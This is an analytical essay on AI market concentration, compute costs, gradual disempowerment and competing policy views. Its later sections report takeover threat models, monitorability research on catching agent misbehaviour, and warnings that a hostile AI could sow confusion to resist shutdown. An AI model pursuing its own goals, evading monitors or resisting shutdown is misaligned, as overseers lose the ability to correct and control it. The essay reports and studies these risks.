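A hospital, for example, could use AI to help its nurses diagnose more illnesses or to employ fewer nurses. Which is easier depends partly on what the leading AI companies choose to build. Saeri and colleagues draw on Acemoglu's *Harms of AI* (2022) for the point that market forces alone are unlikely to correct the damage to competition, workers and political debate, because a few firms steer the technology. This view is more hopeful than the idea that a lead in AI reinforces itself, since stronger unions or different rules could turn the same technology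 to other uses.

AI can harm workers without transforming the economy. Korinek and Vipra cite a 2024 estimate by Acemoglu that generative AI would add only 0.07% a year to growth over ten years. They note that market concentration in AI would hardly matter with so little growth, though the estimate predates the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026. But an employer can profit from replacing a worker with a machine that is only slightly cheaper, and the worker then loses a wage while the economy gains very little.

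Lovén adds that model access can affect politics without any lobbying. If citizens use AI to understand public questions, their ability to take part depends on which model they can run and who trained it. People with poor access would still have one vote each, but less help deciding how to use it.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without a sudden AI takeover. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Companies need workers and customers, and cultures need people to carry them on. Because they are needed, people can make demands by striking, shopping elsewhere, refusing orders or voting a government out. If AI does the work and the thinking more cheaply, people lose much of this leverage.

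This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, whether that owner was a ministry or a company. The ministry could still raise its revenue from a few AI companies, run its offices without clerks and break up a protest without any police officer's agreement. Perfect technical alignment would not ensure that the ministry served the public.

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human influence over the economy, culture and politics to reinforce one another. A government that no longer depends on taxes from wages has less reason to protect workers, and AI-generated culture could make it harder for people to organise in response.

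Rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil, are the nearest existing comparison. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government that lives on taxes from AI with those of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It says that most people in such states live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for many public jobs and subsidies. But their citizens have little say over who governs them, so the comparison supports the narrower claim that a government that does not need its people's labour may provide for them without being accountable to them. Norway has large oil revenues and is a strong democracy, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil, so institutions that predate such revenues may survive them.

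The economic part of the argument depends on AI replacing people very widely. Suppose machines did 95% of the work in a port and a few hundred mechanics did the rest. The mechanics could still close the port by going on strike, though this might protect only the mechanics. For most people to lose their economic leverage, very few such jobs could remain. Saeri and colleagues use the argument to help explain estimates that run only to September 2030, so replacement would have to be far along by then to account for those estimates. The argument could still serve as a warning about later decades if replacement took longer.

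The cultural part of the argument depends less on AI replacing workers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If the people in these teams let the assistant's values replace their own, and the teams still outperform people working alone, important work could come to reflect human values less even while people still hold the jobs.

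### Replies to the disempowerment argument

The post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that if wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earned wages at all, competition from new copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax any surplus at more than 50%. People with money would also keep their influence over culture through what they buy. The few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and would have strong reasons to keep control.

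On this view, if AI is aligned, the likely danger is that a small group of people ends up with power. The post's guess is that everyone losing power despite technical alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. This is a serious objection to the idea that all humans would lose control, but it does not answer the panel's worry about power centralization. The point about tax also assumes that a government would want to tax AI and share the money with people it no longer needs, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

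The post adds that a gradual problem gives society time to understand it and respond, perhaps with help from AI. Narechania and Sitaraman disagree because they think delay gives companies time to entrench themselves. Extra time helps only if people learn about the problem faster than they lose the power to act on it.

Readers raised similar objections in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. One asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, given that they already profit from companies they barely understand. Another considered whether an aligned assistant would warn people of trouble and help them coordinate, but noted that an assistant that follows a person's preferences may follow a preference not to disrupt the status quo. A co-author agreed with much of the criticism and said that gradual disempowerment mattered partly because it could make an AI takeover more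 likely.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the people who would resist. People act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of losing power to AI could likewise produce strikes, new parties or bans well before most people had lost it. The same objection applies to the loop between commercial and political power, since a company's growing influence may provoke a campaign to restrain it. Resistance can fail, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, it has the best chance of success while employers and governments still need people.

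### Safeguards and competition under the structural view

Technical safeguards are still useful. Saeri and colleagues point out that a single model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard on that model can reduce several risks at once. The panel expected practical mitigations to lower every risk it rated. Proponents of the structural view argue that developers often have too little reason to use safeguards fully, and that even good safeguards do not determine who owns AI or who benefits from it.

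The view is compatible with several companies sharing the market. Narechania and Sitaraman worry about an oligopoly. Korinek and Vipra described OpenAI as having a large technical lead in September 2023, but by November 2024 sixteen laboratories had models better than the original GPT-4. They still thought economies of scale might concentrate the market later. Gradual disempowerment could also happen with many developers, and the strongest version in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* has about twenty frontier companies competing across several geopolitical blocs.

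The worries about concentration and moral hazard can conflict. In the worked example, a developer with no rivals would delay because it would lose only $0.4 billion by doing so, while a developer facing competition would release. The monopolist would also release if its political influence cut its share of the harm below 4%. Breaking up a dominant AI company could therefore spread power more widely but make each of the new companies less cautious, unless the same safety rules bound them all.

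## Three opposing views about competition, concentration and technical safety

Critics of the structural explanation also disagree about the tension between spreading power and keeping developers cautious. Some economists and industry analysts think competition is already reducing the leaders' advantage. Many people who fear a catastrophe want fewer developers, so that someone can supervise them all. Others think it matters little who owns AI systems until someone can reliably control them.

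### Competition spreads the advantage

The case for competition begins with how similar the leading models are. Korinek and Vipra used ratings from a website where people compare two models' answers to the same request. As with chess ratings, a model that leads another by Δ points has a 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)) chance of giving the preferred answer. In November 2024 OpenAI's top model led Google's by 37 points, which gave it a 55% chance against Google's model, and it had a 58% chance against the fourth-placed model, from Anthropic.

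When companies sell very similar products, each can win customers by charging slightly less than the others, so prices fall towards marginal cost. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market was close to it, because many observers believed that the leading companies' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Such prices leave almost nothing to pay for training. They also leave a company without profits to spend on gaining a future lead or on politics, although investors can cover the shortfall for a while.

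Newcomers were also catching up. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it had a model in the top three. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market. Few people can spend as much as Musk, so xAI's success is weak evidence of how many others could follow. Meta had also started late. It gave its Llama models away, which it could afford to do because it earns its money from advertising.

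*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the price of the cheapest models halves about every 13 months and that of mid-range models about every 19 months. The price of flagship models has not fallen steadily, because models that reason at length before they answer cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't.

The same paper measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A market with one company scores 10,000, one with two equal companies scores 5,000, and one with five equal companies scores 2,000. The index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. That is a large drop, but the 2023 American merger guidelines still class any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

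Open-weight models can hold prices down even for customers who never use them, because those customers could switch. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) applies this reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at about a twentieth of the price. According to industry reports, DeepSeek's prices have been a reference point for other Chinese suppliers' prices since early 2025, including those charged to customers who never switched. Market shares alone may therefore exaggerate the leading suppliers' power over prices.

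Many customers still pay for more expensive models. *State of AI* (2026) analyses 100 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. It finds almost no relation between a model's price and how much people use it. Customers tend to choose OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for valuable work and cheap open-weight models for high-volume work.

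*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) attributes this partly to the cost of switching and partly to customers who want a supplier they can hold to account. After the R1 release in January 2025, people used more of both open and closed models, and demand for compute did not fall. When another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026, shares of other Chinese laboratories fell most. This suggests investors expected K3 to take customers from other cheap models more than from the expensive American ones.

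### Has the foundation-model era ended?

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) takes the argument for competition furthest. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that serves as the base for other products. Companies create one mainly through pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text. Grogan argues that pre-training no longer gives anyone a lasting advantage because the text is mostly public, DeepSeek has published its methods, and customers can switch models in an afternoon.

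On this view, training was expensive largely because of how the industry financed itself. Cloud companies invested in developers, who spent the money on cloud computing. This gave the cloud companies both revenue and a growing stake in the developers, so they had little reason to push developers to spend less. DeepSeek then trained a reasoning model, R1, for a reported cost of under $6 million. Grogan adds that OpenAI used less compute to pre-train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 but still got a better model because of the later stages of training.

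Several of these claims go further than the evidence. DeepSeek's figure covers a final training run but not the research and experiments before it, so it is not what a newcomer would have to spend to reach the same result. Later training and long reasoning also take compute, so the advantage of owning a lot of it may have moved to those stages. The claimed "parity" also comes after a delay. The UK's AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier on cybersecurity tasks.

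Grogan's own revenue figures also count against the idea that models are interchangeable. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $3 billion in May 2025 to about $9 billion at the end of the year, well after DeepSeek had released R1 for anyone to download. Customers would hardly have paid that much if they saw no difference between the models. Grogan can reply that Anthropic was still losing money, so its growing sales don't yet show that its lead will last.

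Grogan only partly disagrees with the structural explanation. He thinks cloud companies have a lasting advantage that model developers lack, because moving huge stores of data is slow and expensive and because cloud companies have spent years obtaining the security approvals needed for government work. He also expects governments to take control of AI for military and intelligence purposes. If he is right, model developers could compete fiercely while much power was concentrated in the state and in the cloud companies they depend on.

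In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) suggest another way to spread the advantage. A program called a router would send each question to whichever of thousands of specialised models suits it best, rather than to one giant model, and independent "judge" models would rate the candidates. A small company with an excellent legal model could then find customers without a frontier developer's budget. They accept much of the argument about structural problems, including that compute costs exclude most organisations and that competing companies have reasons to under-report risks. Several of them work for Martian, which builds routers. A company that ran a popular router could itself become a gatekeeper, because it would decide which models got the customers.

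This view and the structural explanation differ mainly on whether the leaders' profits will last. Competition does less to address moral hazard, because it also makes delay more expensive for a cautious developer.

### Fewer developers would be safer

People who want fewer developers see cheap models and rapid copying as the danger. They argue that if only a few organisations could build the most powerful models, inspectors could visit all of them, and a handful of executives could agree to slow down. Once a developer releases such a model for anyone to download, terrorists can get it too, and nobody can recall it.

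Another argument is that the risk of disaster grows with the number of developers. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of releasing a disastrously unsafe model, independently of the others. With three developers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With twenty, it is 64%. But this calculation assumes that a developer in a small group is no more reckless than one in a large group. If a single developer had a 70% chance of releasing such a model, the risk would be higher than with all twenty.

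The strictest proposals would allow only one developer of advanced AI in the world. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium to fill this role. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do any mental work a person can.) Its member states would share the benefits and forbid advanced AI development everywhere else.

Other advocates would limit what developers may release or how fast they may go. The journalist Derek Thompson has written that AI's dangers justify extraordinary rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance that AI will outperform every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while his fellow researcher Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They agreed that even a 20% chance calls for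 a serious plan, and that antagonising China makes little sense if the world may need a treaty.

A small group of AI companies might be able to slow down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. Such an agreement would be hard to reach, but it would be even harder among twenty companies in six countries.

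Christiano also says the main weakness of relying on a small group is that it may not stay small. He says "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into both companies' systems, with enough access to copy most of their research on algorithms. If the leaders slowed down for safety, a thief could take their methods and race ahead. He therefore wants them to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is much better, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. He admits that few people share his view.

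Supporters of this view can accept almost all of the structural explanation about compute and market concentration, but they see the high barrier to entry as something governments could use. The obvious objection is that a company powerful enough to be one of three in the world is also well placed to resist its inspectors. A joint international project would remove the private owner, but its member governments would then hold the power and would need supervision themselves.

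### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think limiting the number of developers would increase the risks from AI. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which was slow to change how factories worked. They expect people to keep control of AI by mostly familiar means, including audits, access controls and safety regulation.

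They use the word "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models. They doubt that governments could enforce these for long, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. As costs fell, more people would be able to train a powerful model, and governments would need harsher measures to stop them.

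The policies would also concentrate power. If fewer companies sold models, more applications would share the same flaws, much as computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. A country that relied on keeping AI scarce would also be badly prepared if someone leaked a model's weights.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the model, at the points where attacks do their damage. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, because the harm depends on the rest of the fraudster's plan. Refusing all such requests would hurt honest users. Email filters, safer web browsers and staff training can stop the fraud whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would also have suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials to guard against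 biological weapons.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can control the spread of nuclear weapons to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to make. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such physical bottleneck for AI and think nonproliferation can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a few months at most. Their claim seems too strong for training new frontier models, which takes large numbers of chips from a very short supply chain. It is more convincing for models that people can already download, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

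Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that security researchers have had "superhuman" tools for finding software flaws for years. Anyone could download these tools, but they helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Still, the early internet was rough, and the two recall 15-year-olds who knocked major shopping websites offline. They expect that schools, hospitals and power grids could be at real risk during the transition to AI, and they accept that restricting access to the strongest models might help for a short time.

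Under Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative, governments would have to provide money, advice and early warnings to thousands of hospitals and town councils, whereas a ban would require only one order to a few companies. They acknowledge that the US government is bad at this kind of work. Someone who agrees with them about the ideal policy could still prefer a flawed restriction to a defence programme that is never carried out.

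Much of their argument supports the structural explanation. They rank inequality, job losses and concentrated power above catastrophic misalignment. They also argue that companies race to cut corners on safety when they can leave others to bear the consequences, and that such races end when regulation makes the companies bear them. They are more hopeful than Saeri and colleagues that ordinary regulation can do this. They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its unit. On social media, by contrast, harm is hard to trace to a product, and they think neither customers nor regulators did enough.

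Narayanan and Kapoor would give little weight to the panel's percentages. They argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events or a precise model of how the event comes about, and that AI catastrophes have neither. They also concede that spreading AI widely, as they advise, helps if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence (a system far more capable than people at nearly everything) harder to contain. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course.

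### Control before distribution

People who put technical safety first see that concession as central. They argue that owning an AI system gives someone power only if the system does what its owner wants. If it doesn't, sharing it more fairly just gives more people something they cannot control. In their view, researchers must learn to control AI systems before societies can sensibly decide how to distribute them.

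Christiano made the urgent version of this case in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and make the important decisions, and that anyone who tried to stop them would have no more chance than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He puts the odds of a takeover at about even if development continues as fast as possible.

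In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and said that no current approach on its own has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. Part of the plan is for AI systems to find the solution while they are rapidly improving. These are one researcher's judgments, and he was speaking as a private citizen, but as a member of OpenAI's board he has no obvious commercial reason to make them.

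The evidence on present systems is more modest but still worrying. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports the AI Security Institute's tests of whether people can catch misbehavior by an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out long tasks by itself. A common method is to have a second model read the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and block anything harmful. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

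They also mention recent incidents in which agents did not behave as intended, including one during the institute's own testing. These incidents count against part of *AI as Normal Technology*, which argued that a system prone to misreading its instructions would fail in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. However, monitoring can fail without leading to a takeover, and the tests do not show how likely Christiano's scenario is.

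Another advantage of technical work, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, is that one safeguard can reduce several risks at once. A reliable method of control would help with accidents, deception and agents that exceed their instructions. It would help much less with misuse because, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, an obedient model may obey a fraudster whose request looks innocent.

Proponents of the structural view reply that incentives decide whether developers use the safeguards they have. Suppose a safeguard removes a share *e* of the risk from any model that has it, and developers apply it to a share *a* of models. If the models are otherwise equally risky, a share 1 − *ea* of the original risk remains. When a safeguard removes 90% of the risk but only half the models have it (*e* = 0.9, *a* = 0.5), 55% of the risk remains. Perfecting the safeguard would cut that to 50%, while getting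 developers to apply it to every model would cut it to 10%.

If the safeguard is poor and nearly everyone uses it, improving it reduces risk far more than spreading it further. With *e* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.9, 82% of the risk remains. Universal use would cut that only to 80%, but raising *e* to 0.9 would cut it to 19%. Controlling superintelligence seems closer to this case, because no incentive can make a company use a method nobody has invented. Better incentives could still persuade the company to wait.

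Weak security is closer to the case of a good safeguard that too few developers use. Christiano thinks the companies could fix it within about a year, but they keep improving algorithms that he believes a thief could easily take. He also told Patel that the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers went at full speed without precautions that slow them down. Much of the danger he describes therefore depends on how fast developers choose to go, which commercial pressure influences.

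Concentration and mistrust could also make AI harder to control. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that a hostile system could play people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government tried to shut the system down, the public might not be able to tell whether the AI was the problem or whether a government or technology company was abusing it. People who already distrust powerful companies would be easier to confuse. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees have the deep access that safety research needs.

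Solving control first and leaving distribution for later has a further difficulty. Reliable control of AI would let a ruler do without the human officials and soldiers whose leverage Kulveit and colleagues fear losing, so solving the technical problem could make concentrated power more dangerous. This is a reason to work on both problems at once, though it does not make control less urgent.

### Where the four views disagree

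Some of the disagreements are about facts and others are about priorities. Christiano, for example, expects AI to speed up AI research, as proponents of the structural explanation do, but he worries more about losing control of the resulting systems than about one company's lead. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a mix of these views. They share the structural concern about concentrated power, expect AI to keep spreading, and think regulation can deal with most races to cut corners.

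| Disputed question | Structural explanation | Competition spreads the advantage | Fewer developers are safer | Technical safety first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do compute costs exclude rivals? | Yes, and the largest companies gain most | Less and less, as cheaper methods and open-weight models spread | To some extent, and governments should make use of it | Perhaps, but this matters less than whether anyone can control the models |
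| Does access to the best model compound? | Yes, because it helps its owner build the next one | Not for long, because rivals copy and catch up | It may, which is a reason to supervise the few who have it | It may, and people could lose control in the process |
| Do money and political power reinforce each other? | Yes | Only weakly among developers if competition removes their profits; cloud companies may be an exception | They may, so public supervision must be strong | They may, but an owner gains lasting power only from a system that obeys |
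| Does competition weaken safety? | Yes, when other people bear most of the harm | Not necessarily, if customers can recognise unsafe products and leave | Yes, and each extra developer adds to the danger | Yes, because haste leaves less time to secure and test models |

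## Does the cost of compute keep rivals out?

The structural explanation starts from the claim that only the richest companies can afford to develop frontier AI. But a high cost of entry does not always keep rivals out. New airlines still appear, even though they need aircraft before they can sell a ticket. A newcomer stays out when it doesn't expect to earn back what it spends, which depends on how much it can sell, what its rivals charge and how fast the cost of entry is changing.

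### Training costs and price wars

Korinek and Vipra describe a large fixed cost for pre-training a model, a smaller fixed cost for adapting it to a particular use, such as health advice, and a low cost for running it. They cite an estimate that the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens, which was probably close to its own cost. A developer can spread the cost of pre-training over many industries as well as many customers, because the same model can edit text, plan holidays and check code.

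Chips and skilled people are both scarce, and a shortage of one worsens the shortage of the other. Researchers prefer employers with enough compute for ambitious work, so a company that cannot get chips also finds it hard to hire.

Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion to train equally good models, and each spends $2 to serve a million tokens. The first sells a billion of these million-token units and the second sells 100 million. The average cost per unit, *F*/*q* + *c*, is $3 for the first developer and $12 for the second. At a price of $4 a unit, the first makes a profit of $1 billion and the second loses $800 million.

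A price war would make entry even harder. The larger developer can't recover the money it spent on training, so it gains from any sale above $2. If it cuts its price to $2.10, a newcomer that matches the price earns 10 cents a unit and must sell ten billion units to recover its $1 billion, ten times what the larger developer sells. At $2, the newcomer could never recover the money. A newcomer that expects a price war may stay out even while the price is $4.

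The larger developer can't fund this for long from its own earnings. At $2.10 it earns $100 million above its running costs, and its next model may cost another $1 billion or more. Investors or a more profitable part of the company would have to pay the difference. Korinek and Vipra see a precedent in the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many firms entered the market and lost money for years in the hope of dominating it later, and the few survivors then earned monopoly profits.

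Grogan argues that AI developers face a similar trap, because open-weight models push prices towards marginal cost while fixed costs stay enormous. Anthropic's 2026 results don't fit that pattern yet. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter. It made a loss in the third quarter, but this included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation scheme. Anthropic must have been charging well above its running costs, so prices near marginal cost can't be what kept newcomers out in 2026, although fear of a future price war still could be.

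### How large is the fixed cost?

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that the fixed cost is small compared with the market. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. Under the simple formula above, one firm is always cheaper, because a second firm has to train a second model. But the extra cost is only *F*, which revenue can easily cover if customers pay many times that amount. Goldstein and Salib estimate that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion and serving ChatGPT's users cost around $5 billion. OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was more than $13 billion. On these figures, several companies could cover their costs.

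The cost of one training run is only part of what a developer must spend before it has a model to sell. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year. At that split, research and training would have cost about $8 billion, eight times the figure that Goldstein and Salib use. OpenAI's compute bill was also larger than its revenue.

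These numbers roughly show the advantage of size. A developer with the same research budget and a quarter of OpenAI's customers would have spent $8 billion on research and $2 billion on serving customers. Its compute cost per customer would have been 2.5 times OpenAI's. Goldstein and Salib answer that the leading companies lose money mainly because they invest so much in growth, and that their earlier investments have paid off. Anthropic's second-quarter profit supports this. But a newcomer would also have to pay for that growth to keep up.

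### A bigger market may not bring in more developers

If the fixed cost of developing a model stayed the same, growth in demand would make room for more developers. Suppose developers together earn $10 billion a year above marginal cost, and each needs $1 billion a year for research and training. Up to ten developers can then cover their costs. If the market grows tenfold, up to 100 can, although competition among that many would probably lower prices and leave room for fewer.

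The fixed cost may rise as the market grows, because developers choose how much to spend on quality. In a larger market, a slight improvement in a model brings in more money, so each developer has a reason to raise its research budget, and its rivals must follow or lose customers. If keeping up costs each developer a fifth of the market's total revenue above marginal cost, there is room for only five developers, whether the market is worth $10 billion or $100 billion. The economist John Sutton, who developed this theory in the early 1990s, called such spending an endogenous sunk cost. It is sunk because a firm cannot recover it, and endogenous because competition between firms determines its size.

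Under Sutton's theory, newcomers stay out even when margins are generous, as Anthropic's were in the second quarter, because the leaders spend so much of the money on better models. A price war, by contrast, keeps newcomers out by making margins too thin to repay the entry cost.

Recent history fits Sutton's theory fairly well. In November 2024 Korinek and Vipra listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as the developers of the top four models. In 2026 Goldstein and Salib put the same companies at the frontier, though with a "maybe" for xAI. The leading group didn't grow, even though the market became far larger over that period. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion to $30 billion, on Epoch AI's figures, and OpenAI planned to triple its compute budget to $50 billion for 2026. However, the two lists are less than two years apart, and a new company needs time to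 build data centres and hire people. Sutton's theory also allows for many small firms at the cheap end of a market, so the large number of open-weight developers is no evidence against it.

Korinek and Vipra leave open whether training costs or expected profits will rise faster. They cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems had been roughly tripling each year. If that continued, the money available would also have to triple each year to support the same number of developers.

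### Diminishing returns make it easier to stay close

Scaling laws describe how a model improves as developers train it with more compute. They usually measure quality by the model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Some loss always remains because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, the reducible loss, falls as a power of compute:

reducible loss = *k* × *C*^(−*a*)

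In this formula, *C* is compute, *k* is a constant and *a* is the exponent that determines how quickly the loss falls. With an illustrative exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Halving the reducible loss would take about a million times the compute. If both used equally good methods, a developer with a third of the leader's compute would have a reducible loss only about 6% higher.

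Goldstein and Salib conclude that it is enormously expensive to have the world's best model but cheap to have one nearly as good. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that better methods halve the cost of reaching any given level of ability every eight months. GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million to train and came out in March 2023, so at that rate an equally good model should have cost about $16 million by December 2024. DeepSeek reported a cost of a little over $5 million for V3, which was considerably better than GPT-4. The V3 figure, like DeepSeek's figure for R1, leaves out earlier research, but Goldstein and Salib point out that others can now repeat the result without paying for that research again.

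They compare this to a nineteenth-century railway whose construction cost halved every eight months. A second company could wait a few years, lay track for a fraction of the price and undercut the first. The comparison works better for customers who are content with an old model than for those who want the newest, because the frontier keeps moving. Over two years, the cost of matching an old model falls to an eighth of what it was, but if frontier spending triples each year, the cost of training a new leading model rises ninefold.

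How much that matters depends on what customers will pay for a small improvement, and loss is a poor guide to this. A slightly better model might write almost the same email, or it might finish a week-long programming job that the other model can't. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that willingness to pay rises less than in proportion to quality, in line with the view of AI as a normal technology. It mentions the opposite assumption as an option for those who expect AI improvements to be exceptionally transformative. Under that assumption, a developer could profit from using ten times the compute even though this cut the reducible loss by only 11%, and Sutton's spending race would be worth entering. The paper models a single monopolist, so it cannot show how many rivals would remain after such a race.

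Between January and mid-2026, the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That gap is similar to the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and slightly wider than in October 2025. Some developers may have stayed this close partly by copying stronger models, in which case their low training costs would depend on other developers' expensive training.

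### Who owns the compute and who uses it

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The count covers chips from five suppliers and misses some owners. It converts chips to H100 equivalents by their maximum rated speed, which may differ from their speed in practice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together owned a little over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rented abroad.

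The companies that own compute are often not the ones that use it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips, but many of these are used to choose which ads and videos to show or, at Google, are rented out. Epoch AI therefore separately estimated how much compute the five main frontier developers used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

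| Developer | Compute used (median estimate, H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% |

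The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Much of the uncertainty arises because Google and Meta do not publish how they divide their chips between frontier AI and the rest of their business.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index for these five shares is about 2,200, well above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 American merger guidelines. It could be as high as about 2,800 if the shares are as unequal as the intervals allow. But the index for five companies is always at least 2,000, so a calculation that includes only five will always exceed the threshold.

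The five developers shared the world's compute with many other users. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, assuming that new chips take three months to install. The five used about 38% of that. Their shares of the world total add only about 325 points to the index. Even if users as large as OpenAI had all the remaining compute, the index would be below 1,000. If installation takes six months, the estimated world total falls to about 12 million, of which the five used about half.

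The more relevant figure depends on what the other users could do with their chips. A cloud company that rents out 500,000 chips could rent them to a new developer, so its capacity makes entry easier. A company that needs its chips to recommend videos is much less likely to give them up. The merger guidelines are also meant for shares of sales, whereas compute is an input that developers buy. A developer with few chips and an excellent model could have a large share of sales.

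Goldstein and Salib's argument covers only the market for models, not the markets for chips and cloud computing, which other writers have studied more. They do mention that Google's own chips have challenged Nvidia's near-monopoly. Even if a developer faces little difficulty from rival models, it could still have very few companies to buy compute from.

### Evidence from companies that tried to enter

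OpenAI and Anthropic both overtook Google, a much richer company. In 2017 Google had the money, the data centres and the newly invented transformer, the design behind today's language models. Goldstein and Salib point out that it looked like the obvious future monopolist. The two startups caught up using rented computers and investors' money, so a developer does not need to own compute to reach the frontier.

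xAI's rise was even faster, but what it did next weakens the case that compute is the main barrier and also the case that entry is easy. By the end of 2025 it had around 600,000 H100 equivalents. In 2026 it agreed to rent its entire first large data centre to Anthropic, which would pay up to $15 billion a year for this and part of a second one, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, and xAI evidently expected to earn more from a rival's customers than from using those chips itself. Money had bought xAI a great deal of compute, but that did not bring it enough customers to need it all. It was still planning a large expansion of the second site, so it had not given up.

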